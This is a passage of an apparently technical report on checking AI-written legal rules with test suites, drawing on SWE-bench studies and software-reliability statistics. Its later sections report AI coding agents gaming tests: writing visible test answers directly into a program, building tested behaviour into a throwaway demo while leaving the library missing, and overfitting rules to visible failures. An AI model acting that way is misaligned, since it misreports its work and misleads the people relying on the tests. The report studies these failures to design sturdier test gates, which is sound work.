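Much of the newer evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and writes a patch. The problem counts as solved if the patch passes hidden tests. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to confirm their own fix, not to catch mistakes in other patches.

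In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 attempt all 500 problems. It passed the hidden tests on 425 (85.0%). Other language models then audited each passing patch by writing new tests for it. A new test counted only if the developers' fix passed it and the model's patch failed it. After this audit, 291 patches were left (58.2% of the 500).

The new tests therefore rejected 134 of the 425 patches that had passed, or about 31.5%. The paper reports 26.8% of passing patches, but 26.8 is the drop in percentage points across all 500 problems.

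Another part of the study comes closer to what an authoring model does. Ma and colleagues asked the model to read a problem description and the project's code, then write a *formal specification*, a precise logical statement of what the corrected code must do. On average, only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. In 42.5% of cases, the specification covered only part of the behaviour the problem called for. About 13% ruled out correct behaviour, and every other kind of fault was rare.

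The model was usually right about the things it described but often left things out. If authoring models behave the same way with legislation, missing provisions will be a bigger problem than misstated ones. When the researchers supplied a correct specification instead, the share of problems solved rose to about 95%. They acknowledge that no proof can guarantee that a formal specification matches what people meant by an informal text. The same limit applies to the step from source text to rules in the Aethis system.

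In a larger study, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested 11,041 patches that had already passed, from the 30 highest-ranked systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that the patch affected but the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, and added new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%.

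One of the problems came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to add a new way to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of password to text. Like the missing orbital limit in rule B, the error affects only a kind of input that nobody tested.

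Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic. Another 35 handled the main case but overlooked less common ones. Only 7 had a boundary or off-by-one error, so boundary tests, though useful, would have caught few of these patches.

A first batch of new tests exposed at least one bad patch for 190 of the 500 problems. Increasing coverage with tests for code that had never run raised that number only to 198, while the tests based on plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. A later section describes how to measure a legal test gate by planting errors of this kind.

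### Tests that never checked the change

The highest share of false passes comes from a study of weaker models and much weaker tests. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to make 212 small changes that developers had already made to eight open-source C projects, with one attempt at each change. They ran the projects' own test suites where they could, and two doctoral students inspected every result by hand.

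GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best. Of its 157 changes to projects with usable tests, 124 passed. Chong and colleagues don't say how many of those 124 were wrong, but comparing their test and inspection results for each project shows that at least 69 (56%) were. Most of these were changes to FFmpeg, a collection of tools for audio and video. The inspectors judged only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg changes correct, but all 56 that they tested passed.

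Many of the developers' changes came without a test for the new behaviour, so the suites checked only that the program still did what it had done before. A patch that changed nothing could pass, and in several cases GPT-4o returned the code unchanged.

A legal test gate can fail in the same way after an amendment. Suppose Parliament adds an exception, the authoring model rewrites the rules, and the operator reruns the existing cases. Even if the model ignored the amendment, every old case that the amendment doesn't affect will still pass. The suite needs cases that test the exception before a pass is evidence that the rules handle it correctly.

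Agents that check their own work do somewhat better. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a test chosen by the agent had a patch that failed the hidden tests. Even when the agent picked the file that the hidden tests belonged to, 28% of the patches failed them.

### When the test is wrong

A patch that fails a new test isn't necessarily wrong, because the test may be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked their added tests for all 500 problems and found that the tests for 53 of them required something specific to the developers' own fix. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. If we leave out the 53 problems, 1,683 rejections remain, or 15.2%. The conclusion still holds, but the size of the effect depends on how carefully researchers check the tests.

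The 31.5% figure from SWE-Proof needs more caution. Its auditors looked for any difference in behaviour between the model's patch and the developers' fix, but two correct fixes can behave differently where the problem description leaves a choice open. Wu and colleagues report that the makers of an earlier tool, PatchDiff, inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The 31.5% is best read as the share of passing patches for which the auditors found a suspicious difference. Some of those patches may be acceptable, and the auditors may have missed errors in other patches.

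The original tests can also be too strict. In one SWE-bench problem, the task is to stop a date field on a web form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the code to return the exact text "0-0-0", which isn't in the problem description, so a patch that stops the crash in another sensible way fails.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models look for such tests. Both models flagged 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The researchers then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% of them passed.

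Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. They treat the 61% as an upper limit on how many correct patches the strict tests had rejected.

Correct patches that fail the tests don't cancel out the wrong patches that pass, but they make it hard to calculate the share of wrong patches that SWE-bench's tests miss. If all 75 of the patches that failed in SWE-Proof were wrong, the hidden tests missed 134 of 209 wrong patches, or 64%. But some of the 75 were probably correct.

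Stricter tests can also reject more correct programs. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the set of generated tests that caught the most wrong patches caught 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. An operator who looked only at the miss rate would overlook these rejections.

### Why the results differ so much

The low end of the range comes from *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which rechecked 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the known solution. It submitted them to the official judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site, which rejected only four (about 2%).

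| Study | Passed the tests | Failed a closer check | Share | Purpose of the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 216 patches | 4 | 1.9% | Defeat wrong answers |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 patches | 2,184 | 19.8% | Confirm the developers' fix |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 patches | 134 | 31.5% | Confirm the developers' fix |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 programs | 21 | 44% | Screen out broken programs |
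| Chong and colleagues, GPT-4o only | 124 changes | at least 69 | at least 56% | Protect existing behaviour |

The models, the tasks and the closer checks all differ, so the table is not a ranking. Still, the purpose of the tests seems to explain a good part of the spread. People who set programming contests expect plausible wrong answers and write tests to catch them. The other suites were written for less demanding purposes, and more wrong programs passed them.

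That is encouraging for a legal test gate, because its experts can do what contest setters do. At Aethis, they already write some cases for exceptions and overrides. A suite like that should catch more errors than the same number of random cases, but how many more depends on whether the experts anticipate the mistakes the model makes.

### What carries over to legal and policy rules

Legal and policy rules are usually much smaller than these programs. The crew rule has only 24 kinds of case, few enough to check them all, and a solver can do the equivalent for rules with many more conditions. Eligibility rules also seldom involve calculations like the one behind the circle mistake. An operator with a reference rule can often find every case that a new rule gets wrong, which nobody could do for a patch to FFmpeg.

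A reference rule is hard to get. Ron and colleagues had a program that supplied the right answer to a million cases. For a new statute there is normally no such program, and the gate has only as many expected answers as the experts have time to write. Choosing cases carefully makes each one more useful, but the four to eight per task that Aethis typically used on LegalBench could still miss many errors, even in a small rule.

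The expected answers are also easier to dispute. Even for software, experts often disagree about what counts as correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five opinions on each, and all five agreed on only 118. Legal texts are often less precise than bug reports, and the two readings of the Korean grace period show that a careful expert can be unsure which answer to write down.

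An expected answer can also be too strict, as a SWE-bench test can be. An expert may base the answer on official guidance or established practice that the authoring model never received. A rule that follows the supplied text will then fail, and the model may add a special case just to pass the test. When a rule fails, it is worth checking whether the supplied text supports the expected answer before asking the model to try again.

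An individual program's low failure rate on random cases may also understate how often it would be wrong for real applicants. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the typical faulty program was wrong on about 0.04% of random cases. But real applicants are not random combinations of facts. If a rule omits an exception, the people who need that exception may make up a large share of those who apply.

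For these reasons, none of the percentages in the table is a usable estimate for a legal test gate. They do show that false passes are common when nobody has designed the tests to prevent them. An operator who has not measured its own gate has no good reason to assume that the false-pass share is close to zero.

These studies count wrong programs that pass, but none measures the effect of silent drift. Measuring it would require giving the same task to the same named model before and after an unannounced change, then putting both sets of programs through the same gate. The closest available comparison is between agent systems in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Among programs that passed the same 200-case gate, none of the 11 from Codex was faulty, while 21 of the 37 from the other systems were. Replacing one model with another can therefore change the false-pass share a great deal, even if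 the gate stays the same. An unannounced update to a single model may change it much less.

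## Working out what a passed test suite proves about the error rate

The 200-case gate in Ron and colleagues' experiment let through many faulty programs, and simple arithmetic predicts most of that. Take one rule that is already finished and gives the wrong answer on a fraction *e* of cases. A single case drawn at random misses the error with probability 1 − e. If a tester draws *n* cases independently, the rule passes all of them with probability

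(1 − e)ⁿ

Most of the faulty programs failed on the same 419 cases in a million. Such a program passes 200 random tests 92% of the time. The worst program failed on 10,469 cases in a million, and even it had a 12% chance of passing all 200.

| Share of cases the rule gets wrong | Chance of passing 200 tests | Tests needed to catch it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | about 30,000 |
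| 419 in a million | 92% | about 7,150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | about 3,000 |
| 10,469 in a million | 12% | 285 |
| 1 in 20 | under 0.01% | 59 |

These probabilities reflect the randomness in choosing the test cases. If a gate uses the same 200 cases every time, two rule sets with the same mistake will both pass or both fail, so testing the second provides no new chance to catch the mistake.

### The limit that a clean pass puts on the error rate

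An operator doesn't know e and wants to learn about it from the result. The usual method is to find the error rate at which a clean pass would be a 5% fluke, by solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. For small error rates, the answer is close to

e = 3/n

If a rule passes all *n* random tests, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 4.3% for 68 tests and 1.5% for 200. To show that a rule errs on fewer than 1 case in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random tests without a failure. With four to eight tests, the range Aethis typically used for each LegalBench task, the limit would be between 31% and 53%, even if the tests were a random sample.

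Simpson and colleagues use the same arithmetic for a different purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no correct answers in 70 attempts at scenarios it had previously failed, and from this they calculate an upper limit of 4.19% on its chance of getting one right.

All 48 programs that passed Ron and colleagues' gate were within the 1.5% limit on the error rate, but 21 of them were still wrong. A rule set can easily stay within that limit while refusing a few people it should accept.

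The "95%" usually means that software with an error rate above the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It doesn't mean that 95% of the rules that pass are within the limit. If an authoring model writes mostly bad rules, much more than 5% of the rules that pass could be over the limit.

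The limit applies only to a rule that was finished before the tests could influence it. A model that revises its draft after each failed test breaks that condition.

### How far testing can go

In the early 1990s, engineers applied this arithmetic to aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take about 10 billion hours of testing on average, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years.

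Eligibility rules don't have to meet that standard, and they are much quicker to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input could in theory meet the same target after 16 days of testing. The Aethis engine takes less than a millisecond per case, so it could run 30,000 tests in half a minute.

Producing the expected answers takes the most work. If an expert took ten minutes over each case, 30,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, roughly three years of full-time work. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noticed a similar shift in safety-critical software, where cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible, so doubts about whether the expected answers were right had become more important.

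In their original paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) took a different approach to clean passes. They asked what someone should believe about a system's future after it has run for a period without failing. An observer with no prior knowledge should give it an even chance of running for as long again before it fails. By the same reasoning, a rule that passes 200 random tests has about a 50% chance of getting the next 200 right, and about a 2% chance of getting the next 10,000 right.

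An observer with good reason to trust the system can claim more, but most of that confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the tests. One possible reason for trust is a good track record. If a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An authoring model that had written ten correct rule sets would have a 92% chance of getting the next one right. But the calculation assumes that the same process produces all of them, and the model can drift without anyone noticing.

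Later work allows for an assessor who has only a rough prior belief. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the most pessimistic prediction consistent with what the assessor is willing to state. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a rule errs on at most 0.1% of cases, and states nothing else. After 200 clean tests, their formula gives at least an 80% chance that the rule will also get the next 200 cases right.

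In the pessimistic prediction, the error rate is about 0.46% if the assessor's belief is wrong. A rule with that error rate still has a 40% chance of passing 200 tests, but will probably cause an error soon afterwards. A much worse rule would worry the assessor less, because the tests would almost certainly have caught it.

The 3/n limit ignores the realistic chance that a small rule set is exactly right. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, studies how running without failure should change an assessor's belief that simple software will never fail in its intended setting. A short test run may change that belief very little. Suppose a rule is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 419 cases in a million. After 200 clean tests, the probability that it is perfect rises from 50% to only 52%. Raising that probability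 to 95% takes about 7,030 clean tests.

The results so far assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao dropped that assumption because failures often cluster when similar inputs arrive one after another. In the model they use, a rule that errs on 1% of cases passes 200 independent tests 13% of the time. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the same rule passes all 200 tests 81% of the time. An expert who writes twenty variations on one applicant before moving on to the next creates a similar problem, because even a large suite then contains only a few really different cases.

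### A limit that covers every rule the language allows

The 3/n limit fails when the authoring model can adapt its rule to the tests. A second result from learning theory avoids this problem by covering every rule the model could write.

Suppose the rule language can express *H* different rules. Any particular rule that errs on more than a fraction e of cases passes n random tests with probability less than (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). There can't be more than H such rules. The probability that at least one of them passes is therefore no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, or H × exp(−en). To keep that below a chosen risk *d*, the tester needs

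n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/d)) / e

where "ln" is the natural logarithm. For a language with 2²⁰ rules (about a million), an error rate of 1% and a risk of 5%, the formula gives 1,686 tests. Ruling out a 1% error rate for one finished rule takes 299. Covering a million rules instead of one therefore takes less than six times as many tests, because n grows with the logarithm of H.

The 5% is now the risk of drawing a suite that at least one rule in the language can pass despite erring on more than 1% of cases. With any other suite, a rule in the language that passes errs on at most 1% of cases, whether the authoring model reasoned carefully from the statute, guessed, or fitted the rule to the expected answers.

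The guarantee therefore still holds if the model changes without notice. A changed model may write different rules, but they were already among the H rules that the calculation covered. The rule language and the population of cases from which the tester drew the suite do have to stay the same. If an operator adds a new kind of condition to the language, H goes up and the old suite may be too small.

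Useful rule languages are very large, so the bound can require many tests. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of bound to short programs, where the number of tests grows in proportion to the program's length. A language with 50 symbols and rules up to 100 symbols long allows about 50¹⁰⁰ texts. Ruling out a 1% error rate for all of them, again with a 5% risk, takes about 39,400 tests. Fewer are actually needed, because many texts have the same meaning and only the number of different meanings matters. An operator can also reduce the number of tests substantially by limiting a rule's length or the number of conditions in it.

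Singhal and colleagues assume that the language can express the correct rule. If it can't, the guarantee still holds, but perhaps no rule will pass the tests.

The bound can also treat some rules as more plausible than others. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) gives a version in which each rule has a prior probability *p*, and ln(1/p) replaces ln H. A language model can supply the probabilities. For the same 1% error rate and 5% risk, a rule with a prior probability of one in a thousand needs 991 tests, while one at one in a trillion needs 3,063.

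This version is less robust to drift. The probabilities must be fixed before anyone draws the tests, so they would come from the old model. A changed model may write rules to which the old one assigned very low probability, and the same suite then gives a weaker guarantee for those rules. The operator can detect this if it can still calculate the old model's probabilities.

None of this helps if the language can express every possible rule. If a suite tests 16 of the crew rule's 24 kinds of case, a rule that passes can still give any combination of results on the other eight. That allows 2⁸, or 256, different rules, and 255 of them are wrong.

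The formula is similarly discouraging for larger problems. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, and an unrestricted rule could give any answer for each one. The formula then requires more than 72 million tests to rule out a 1% error rate, although a tester could check every combination with about one million. A test is evidence about an untested case only if the rule language connects the two, for example by requiring one age threshold for everybody.

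### When the tests are not a random sample

Test suites written by experts are not random samples of real cases, because experts deliberately include exceptions and overrides. Simpson and colleagues say that their set of 20 especially hard insurance scenarios isn't meant to be representative of typical legislative drafting. Yet they report confidence intervals for scores on hand-written cases, including 94.7% to 100% for a perfect score on 68 spacecraft scenarios. That interval would describe the error rate among applicants only if the 68 scenarios were a random sample of applicants' cases. Similarly, the 70 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 were ten runs on each of seven scenarios, so the result is strong evidence about those seven scenarios but weak evidence about others.

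A tester who wants a random sample has to decide what to sample from. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Past applications are an obvious source of test cases for a legal rule, but a new statute has none, and old applications leave out people who wrongly assumed they didn't qualify. The mix of applicants can also change after the rule goes into use, which changes the rule's error rate even though the rule stays the same.

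A low overall error rate can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose one applicant in 500 needs an exemption that a rule omits, and the rule wrongly refuses all such applicants. Its overall error rate is 0.2%, well below the 1.5% upper limit established by 200 tests without a failure. A random suite of 200 applicants has a 67% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case the rule passes.

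Sampling the group separately takes far fewer cases. If a tester draws 59 random cases from people who rely on the exemption, and the rule gets them all right, the 95% limit on its error rate within the group is 5%. A random sample of all applicants would need about 29,500 cases to include that many of them. The tester must know that the group exists, though, so the list of exemptions has to come from the source text, not the authored rule.

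The formulas give an upper limit on how often a rule disagrees with the expert who wrote the expected answers, and that expert may be wrong about the law. If the limit is 1.5% and the expert is wrong on 1% of cases, the rule could be wrong on as many as 2.5%. More tests would lower the 1.5% but not the 1%, because a rule that makes the same mistake as the expert still passes.

The quality of the expected answers varies even within the Aethis benchmark. An immigration solicitor with more than twenty years' experience wrote the two sets of immigration cases. The paper's lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases and their expected answers, and no qualified construction-insurance professional has independently checked them. Another 1,000 cases from the same person would enlarge the sample, but the expected answers could still be wrong.

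### What a hand-picked suite can claim

Hand-picked tests can still be very good at catching errors. If a tester instead drew six tests at random, each equally likely to be any of the 24 kinds of case, the two wrong crew rules would often pass all six. Rule B, which leaves out the orbital limit, would pass 45% of the time, and Rule A, which exempts veterans only if they are 60 or over, would pass 59% of the time.

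However often the operator runs it, the careful suite of six from the earlier example will catch rule B and miss rule A. A fixed hand-picked suite either always catches a particular error or never does, depending on the judgment of the person who chose the cases. Random tests are often less efficient, but their chance of missing an error depends only on how common the error is among the cases sampled. They therefore help protect against mistakes nobody thought of, as long as those mistakes aren't too rare.

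A hand-picked suite therefore can't support a percentage. Adding 68 chosen cases to *n* in the 3/n formula is a mistake, even if they are harder than anything a real applicant would bring. The suite does show that the rule gives the expected answer on each listed case, and it can also show that the rule doesn't contain certain mistakes. Any version of the crew rule that simply drops one of the five conditions will fail a suite that meets MC/DC on the correct rule. A suite that covers every kind of case can even show that the rule is right everywhere, but only if the rule treats all cases of one kind alike. A hidden upper age limit of 74 would violate that assumption.

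An operator with enough expert time can use both kinds of test and report them separately. The report might read: "The rule set gave the expected answer on all 68 chosen cases. At least one would have failed if the rule set had left out a listed exemption. The rule set also made no errors on 300 past applications drawn at random after the rules were final, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate for applications like these is 1%."

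## Keeping the tests independent of the model that writes the rules

Passing 300 out of 300 test cases puts an upper limit on a rule's error rate only if the expected answers are right and a wrong rule has a fair chance of failing. The tests may no longer provide that limit if a language model writes them from the rule itself, if the expert misreads the law in the same way as the model that wrote the rule, or if that model sees which tests its rule failed and revises the rule until it passes.

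### When a model writes the tests

A test gate mainly takes experts' time, and having a language model write the test cases too could save some of it. Datla and colleagues built a pipeline that takes a similar approach. After it extracts a rule from a policy, a model uses the rule's own conditions and exceptions to write examples that should comply with the rule and examples that should break it. If the extracted rule lacks an exception, the examples will probably lack it too.

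In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often model-written tests protect an error in ordinary software. They planted small errors, such as an altered constant or a reversed comparison, in code from 145 changes that developers had made to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only the errors that the project's own tests missed and that at least one model-written test could detect.

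For each error, the researchers gave the faulty code to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked it for a test that covered the change. They also gave it the code from before the change, but not the correct new version. The model had up to six turns to revise the test. They then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

| The test passes on | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
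| Faulty code only | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Correct code only | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Neither | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A test that passes only on the faulty code locks the error in. In one SciPy example, the planted error reversed a check for a missing setting, and the model wrote a test that required an ordinary call to crash. That test passes now but will fail when somebody fixes the code. Depending on the project, 3.5 to 6.5 times as many tests locked in an error as revealed one.

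In practice the balance would be worse. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests only so that they could count them, whereas most test-generation tools discard any new test that fails on the code being tested, including every test that reveals an error.

The researchers followed 2,480 of the harmful tests through each project's later changes, and 83% to 91% still passed despite the error at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven began to detect the error.

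In a further simulation, the researchers let errors from successive changes build up in one copy of the code, up to 24 at a time. At the end, the generated tests still protected 83% to 92% of the errors, while the projects' own tests caught 14% to 30%. The range for the projects' own tests is a minimum because it excludes failures that occurred only when all the errors were present and that the researchers couldn't trace to a particular error. Counting those failures would raise the range to between 34% and 57%.

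The 8% to 17% applies only to code with an error that the existing tests missed. The errors were also artificial, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. The problem doesn't depend on those details, though, because a model that treats existing code as correct will write tests that agree with it.

Suppose a model read rule B, the version of the crew rule without the orbital limit, and wrote a test for an unlicensed 65-year-old with no flight hours on an orbital mission. The expected answer would be "accept". If a later version of the authoring model got the orbital limit right, its correct rule set would fail the gate. This would look like a new fault, and the operator might ask the model to restore the error.

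Expected answers should come from the source text, never from the rule. A model can still suggest sets of facts to test, including cases that experts overlook, as long as an expert supplies the answers. Using a different model to write the tests offers limited protection, because different models can misread the same passage, as they did with the circle condition in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

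### When the tests and the rules share a reading of the law

Experts can misread the source text too, so Bae looked for expected answers that came from neither the model nor the person who wrote the tests. Korean listed companies state in their annual reports whether they count as small or medium-sized enterprises. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies for the 2015 to 2023 financial years and compared them with a reference rule he had written by hand.

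The reference rule agreed with 89.1% of the statements. Records like these can expose a missing provision without anyone having to think of it first. Without the transitional provision described earlier, the rule agreed with 83% to 86% of the statements for 2015 to 2017. Adding the provision raised agreement for those years to between 89% and 90%.

The statements also provided evidence about the disputed part of that provision, whether the companies it protected can use the three-year grace period afterwards. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the yearly statements, and in 130 of those the company reported the status that follows from Bae's reading, under which it can never use the grace period. This shows how most of the companies applied the law, but only a court could settle what it means.

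Bae then graded rules written by four language models against both his own rule and the companies' statements. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its rules agreed with Bae's rule in 98.9% of cases but with the statements in only 89.0%. If Bae had graded only against his own rule, the model would have seemed almost perfect.

The choice of answer key also affected how much the way of supplying the law seemed to matter. Gemini wrote some rules from a short fixed list of provisions and others from a fuller selection that Bae's search software had put together. The fuller selection led by 2.1 percentage points when the rules were compared with Bae's rule, but by only 0.6 when they were compared with the companies' statements.

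Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model's rule agrees with the reference rule on a share *a* of cases, and the reference rule agrees with the records on a share *p*. If the model's departures from the reference rule have nothing to do with whether that rule is right, the model's rule agrees with the records on a share

a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

The second term is there because the status is either yes or no, so a rule that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. Any lead is therefore multiplied by 2p − 1, which is 0.78 here. A lead of 2.1 points should have fallen to about 1.6, but it fell to 0.6, so part of the apparent improvement came from copying Bae's reading in cases where the records contradict it.

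This analysis was exploratory, and the lead did not shrink for one of the four models. In the comparison Bae planned in advance, no selection of the law came out ahead across all four. For a test gate, if the same person writes the reference rule and the expected answers, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either matches the law.

### When records are a poor guide to the law

The companies' statements are independent of Bae, but they may still be wrong. Companies assess their own status, and some seem to have copied the previous year's wording. Bae examined nine companies that kept reporting small or medium-sized status in all three years when, on his reading, they did not qualify. Eight repeated, word for word, the sentence they had used while the transitional protection still applied. Statements that a company is *not* small deserve more weight, because the company gives up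 tax and procurement benefits by making them.

Records can also depend on facts missing from the rule's inputs. In a sample of the remaining disagreements, Bae attributed about a third to ownership requirements that his rule left out, and about a quarter to grace periods that the companies had probably used before his data began. An operator who changed the size limits to match those records would make the rule worse.

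Mistakes in processing the records matter too. Bae's software initially misread about 2% of the statements. Before he corrected these errors, the disputed cases split 113 to 104 between the two readings; afterward, they split 130 to 59. An error rate that hardly affects the overall score can change the answer to a question that depends on a few cases.

Established calculators can also be wrong. For US income tax, Bae used TAXSIM, a research calculator from the National Bureau of Economic Research. For one test taxpayer in 2023, TAXSIM returned $176,593.00 instead of the correct $173,949.50 because the version he used still applied the 2022 tax bands. Bae noticed the error when he compared TAXSIM with the model-written rules.

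Some official decisions involve judgment that no fixed rule can reproduce. German hospitals can normally bill for certain operations only if they expect to perform a minimum number of them, and insurers must judge whether there are substantial doubts about a hospital's forecast. Among hospital sites below the threshold, the share that still received permission rose from 34% to 64% during the period Bae studied.

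In the worst case, an agency has misapplied the law for years, and a rule that matches its past decisions perfectly would repeat the mistake. It is safer to have a lawyer examine the cases where the rule and the records disagree than to pass a rule because it matches the records.

### When the model sees its failures and tries again

Suppose an authoring model always misreads a particular clause, but writes a different wrong version each time. If each version has a 5% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of 20 independent versions passes is

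1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Every version is wrong, so the one that the gate accepts is wrong too.

Retries can therefore increase the false-pass share even if the model and the tests stay the same. Suppose the model always gets 90 of 100 clauses right and always misreads the other 10. With one attempt per clause, the gate accepts the 90 correct rules and an average of 0.5 wrong ones, so about 0.6% of accepted rules are wrong. With up to 20 attempts, it accepts an average of 6.4 wrong rules, or almost 7% of the total accepted. In this example, every rule that fails at first and passes later is wrong. Real models also make slips that a second attempt corrects, but the number of attempts is still worth recording.

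These calculations assume *blind* retries, in which the model starts again without learning anything about the tests. It could have written all 20 versions before anyone chose the test cases, so the tests affect which version is accepted but not what the versions contain. This is still true if the model is told only that the suite failed, because that message is the same whatever the test cases contain.

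Showing the model the cases it failed, however, lets each new version depend on the tests. The model can then correct a careless mistake, but if it has misread the clause, it can fit its rule to the visible cases, as in the earlier example of the savings limit. Each revision may remove one more visible failure without correcting the misreading, so the chance of passing no longer stays at 5%. The only general guarantee left is the one from the previous section that covers every rule the language can express.

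*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) compares showing a model the tests with telling it only whether a patch passed. A model revised patches that had failed model-written tests, which it could see. Of the 22 revised patches, 14 failed the developers' hidden tests. When the model received only a pass or fail result, fewer patches passed the model-written tests, but the share of overfitting remained high. Hiding the tests makes it harder to fit a patch to them, but a wrong patch can still pass by chance.

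Feedback also doesn't help with an error that no visible test exposes. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones, depending on the method. In one set of 55 runs, every first draft passed the visible tests, so the model made no revisions. Five of those drafts failed the hidden tests.

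Whether the model chooses its own steps also seems to matter. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) looks at patches that passed a test written by the repair system itself. With SWE-agent, which lets a model choose its steps, 17% to 26% of the tasks that passed this test failed the real tests. With Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence, 4% to 5% did.

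The gap between visible and hidden scores can be very large when there are only a few visible cases. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other AI agents. Eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In one of the eleven, the agent had written the answers to its two visible cases directly into the program. A legal rule tested on four to eight cases could fail in the same way.

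Sometimes a model passes the tests without doing the task. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that were supposed to build a software library. When they could run the tests as they worked, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. A legal rule set would have the same fault if it listed answers for particular applicants instead of stating the statute's conditions. Aethis requires each rule to cite a supporting passage, which makes such a list easier to spot, but a model can still attach a real passage to a wrong rule.

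An unusually long rule can be a sign that it passes its tests but is still wrong. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), an agent had to work out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Of 42 final programs that failed on hidden examples, 36 had a perfect score on the last set of visible ones. Those 36 averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for the programs that succeeded. Legislation sometimes needs a long rule, but a reviewer should look closely at one that gains a special case with every revision.

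### Tests that need no expected answer

An expert may not know exactly how much tax someone owes, but may know that the same person with a higher income shouldn't owe less. *Metamorphic testing* uses such relations. Software changes one fact in a case, runs both versions, and compares the results. Nobody has to work out the right answer for either version, so a tester can run thousands of cases.

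For *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 relations for OpenTaxSolver, a free US tax program. One is that a blind taxpayer's refund must be at least as large as that of an otherwise identical sighted taxpayer. Another concerns the earned income tax credit, a benefit for people on low and moderate incomes. For 2020, a couple filing jointly with an income above $56,844 couldn't receive the credit, so claiming it should have left their refund unchanged.

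The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed this second relation in every test because it didn't check the income limit properly. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed the equivalent tests. For each of the four relations about this credit, the researchers' software produced roughly 18,000 to 36,000 test cases in 15 minutes. The software also found errors when refunds were close to zero and when taxpayers chose between two kinds of deduction. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had written 33 relations by 2025.

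A relation can be wrong about the law, just as an expected answer can. Married people who filed separately couldn't claim the earned income tax credit for 2020 but could for 2021, so the researchers had to change the relation covering them. The relation "a higher income never lowers tax" is safe only for tax before credits, because extra earnings can increase a low-paid worker's credit and reduce the final bill.

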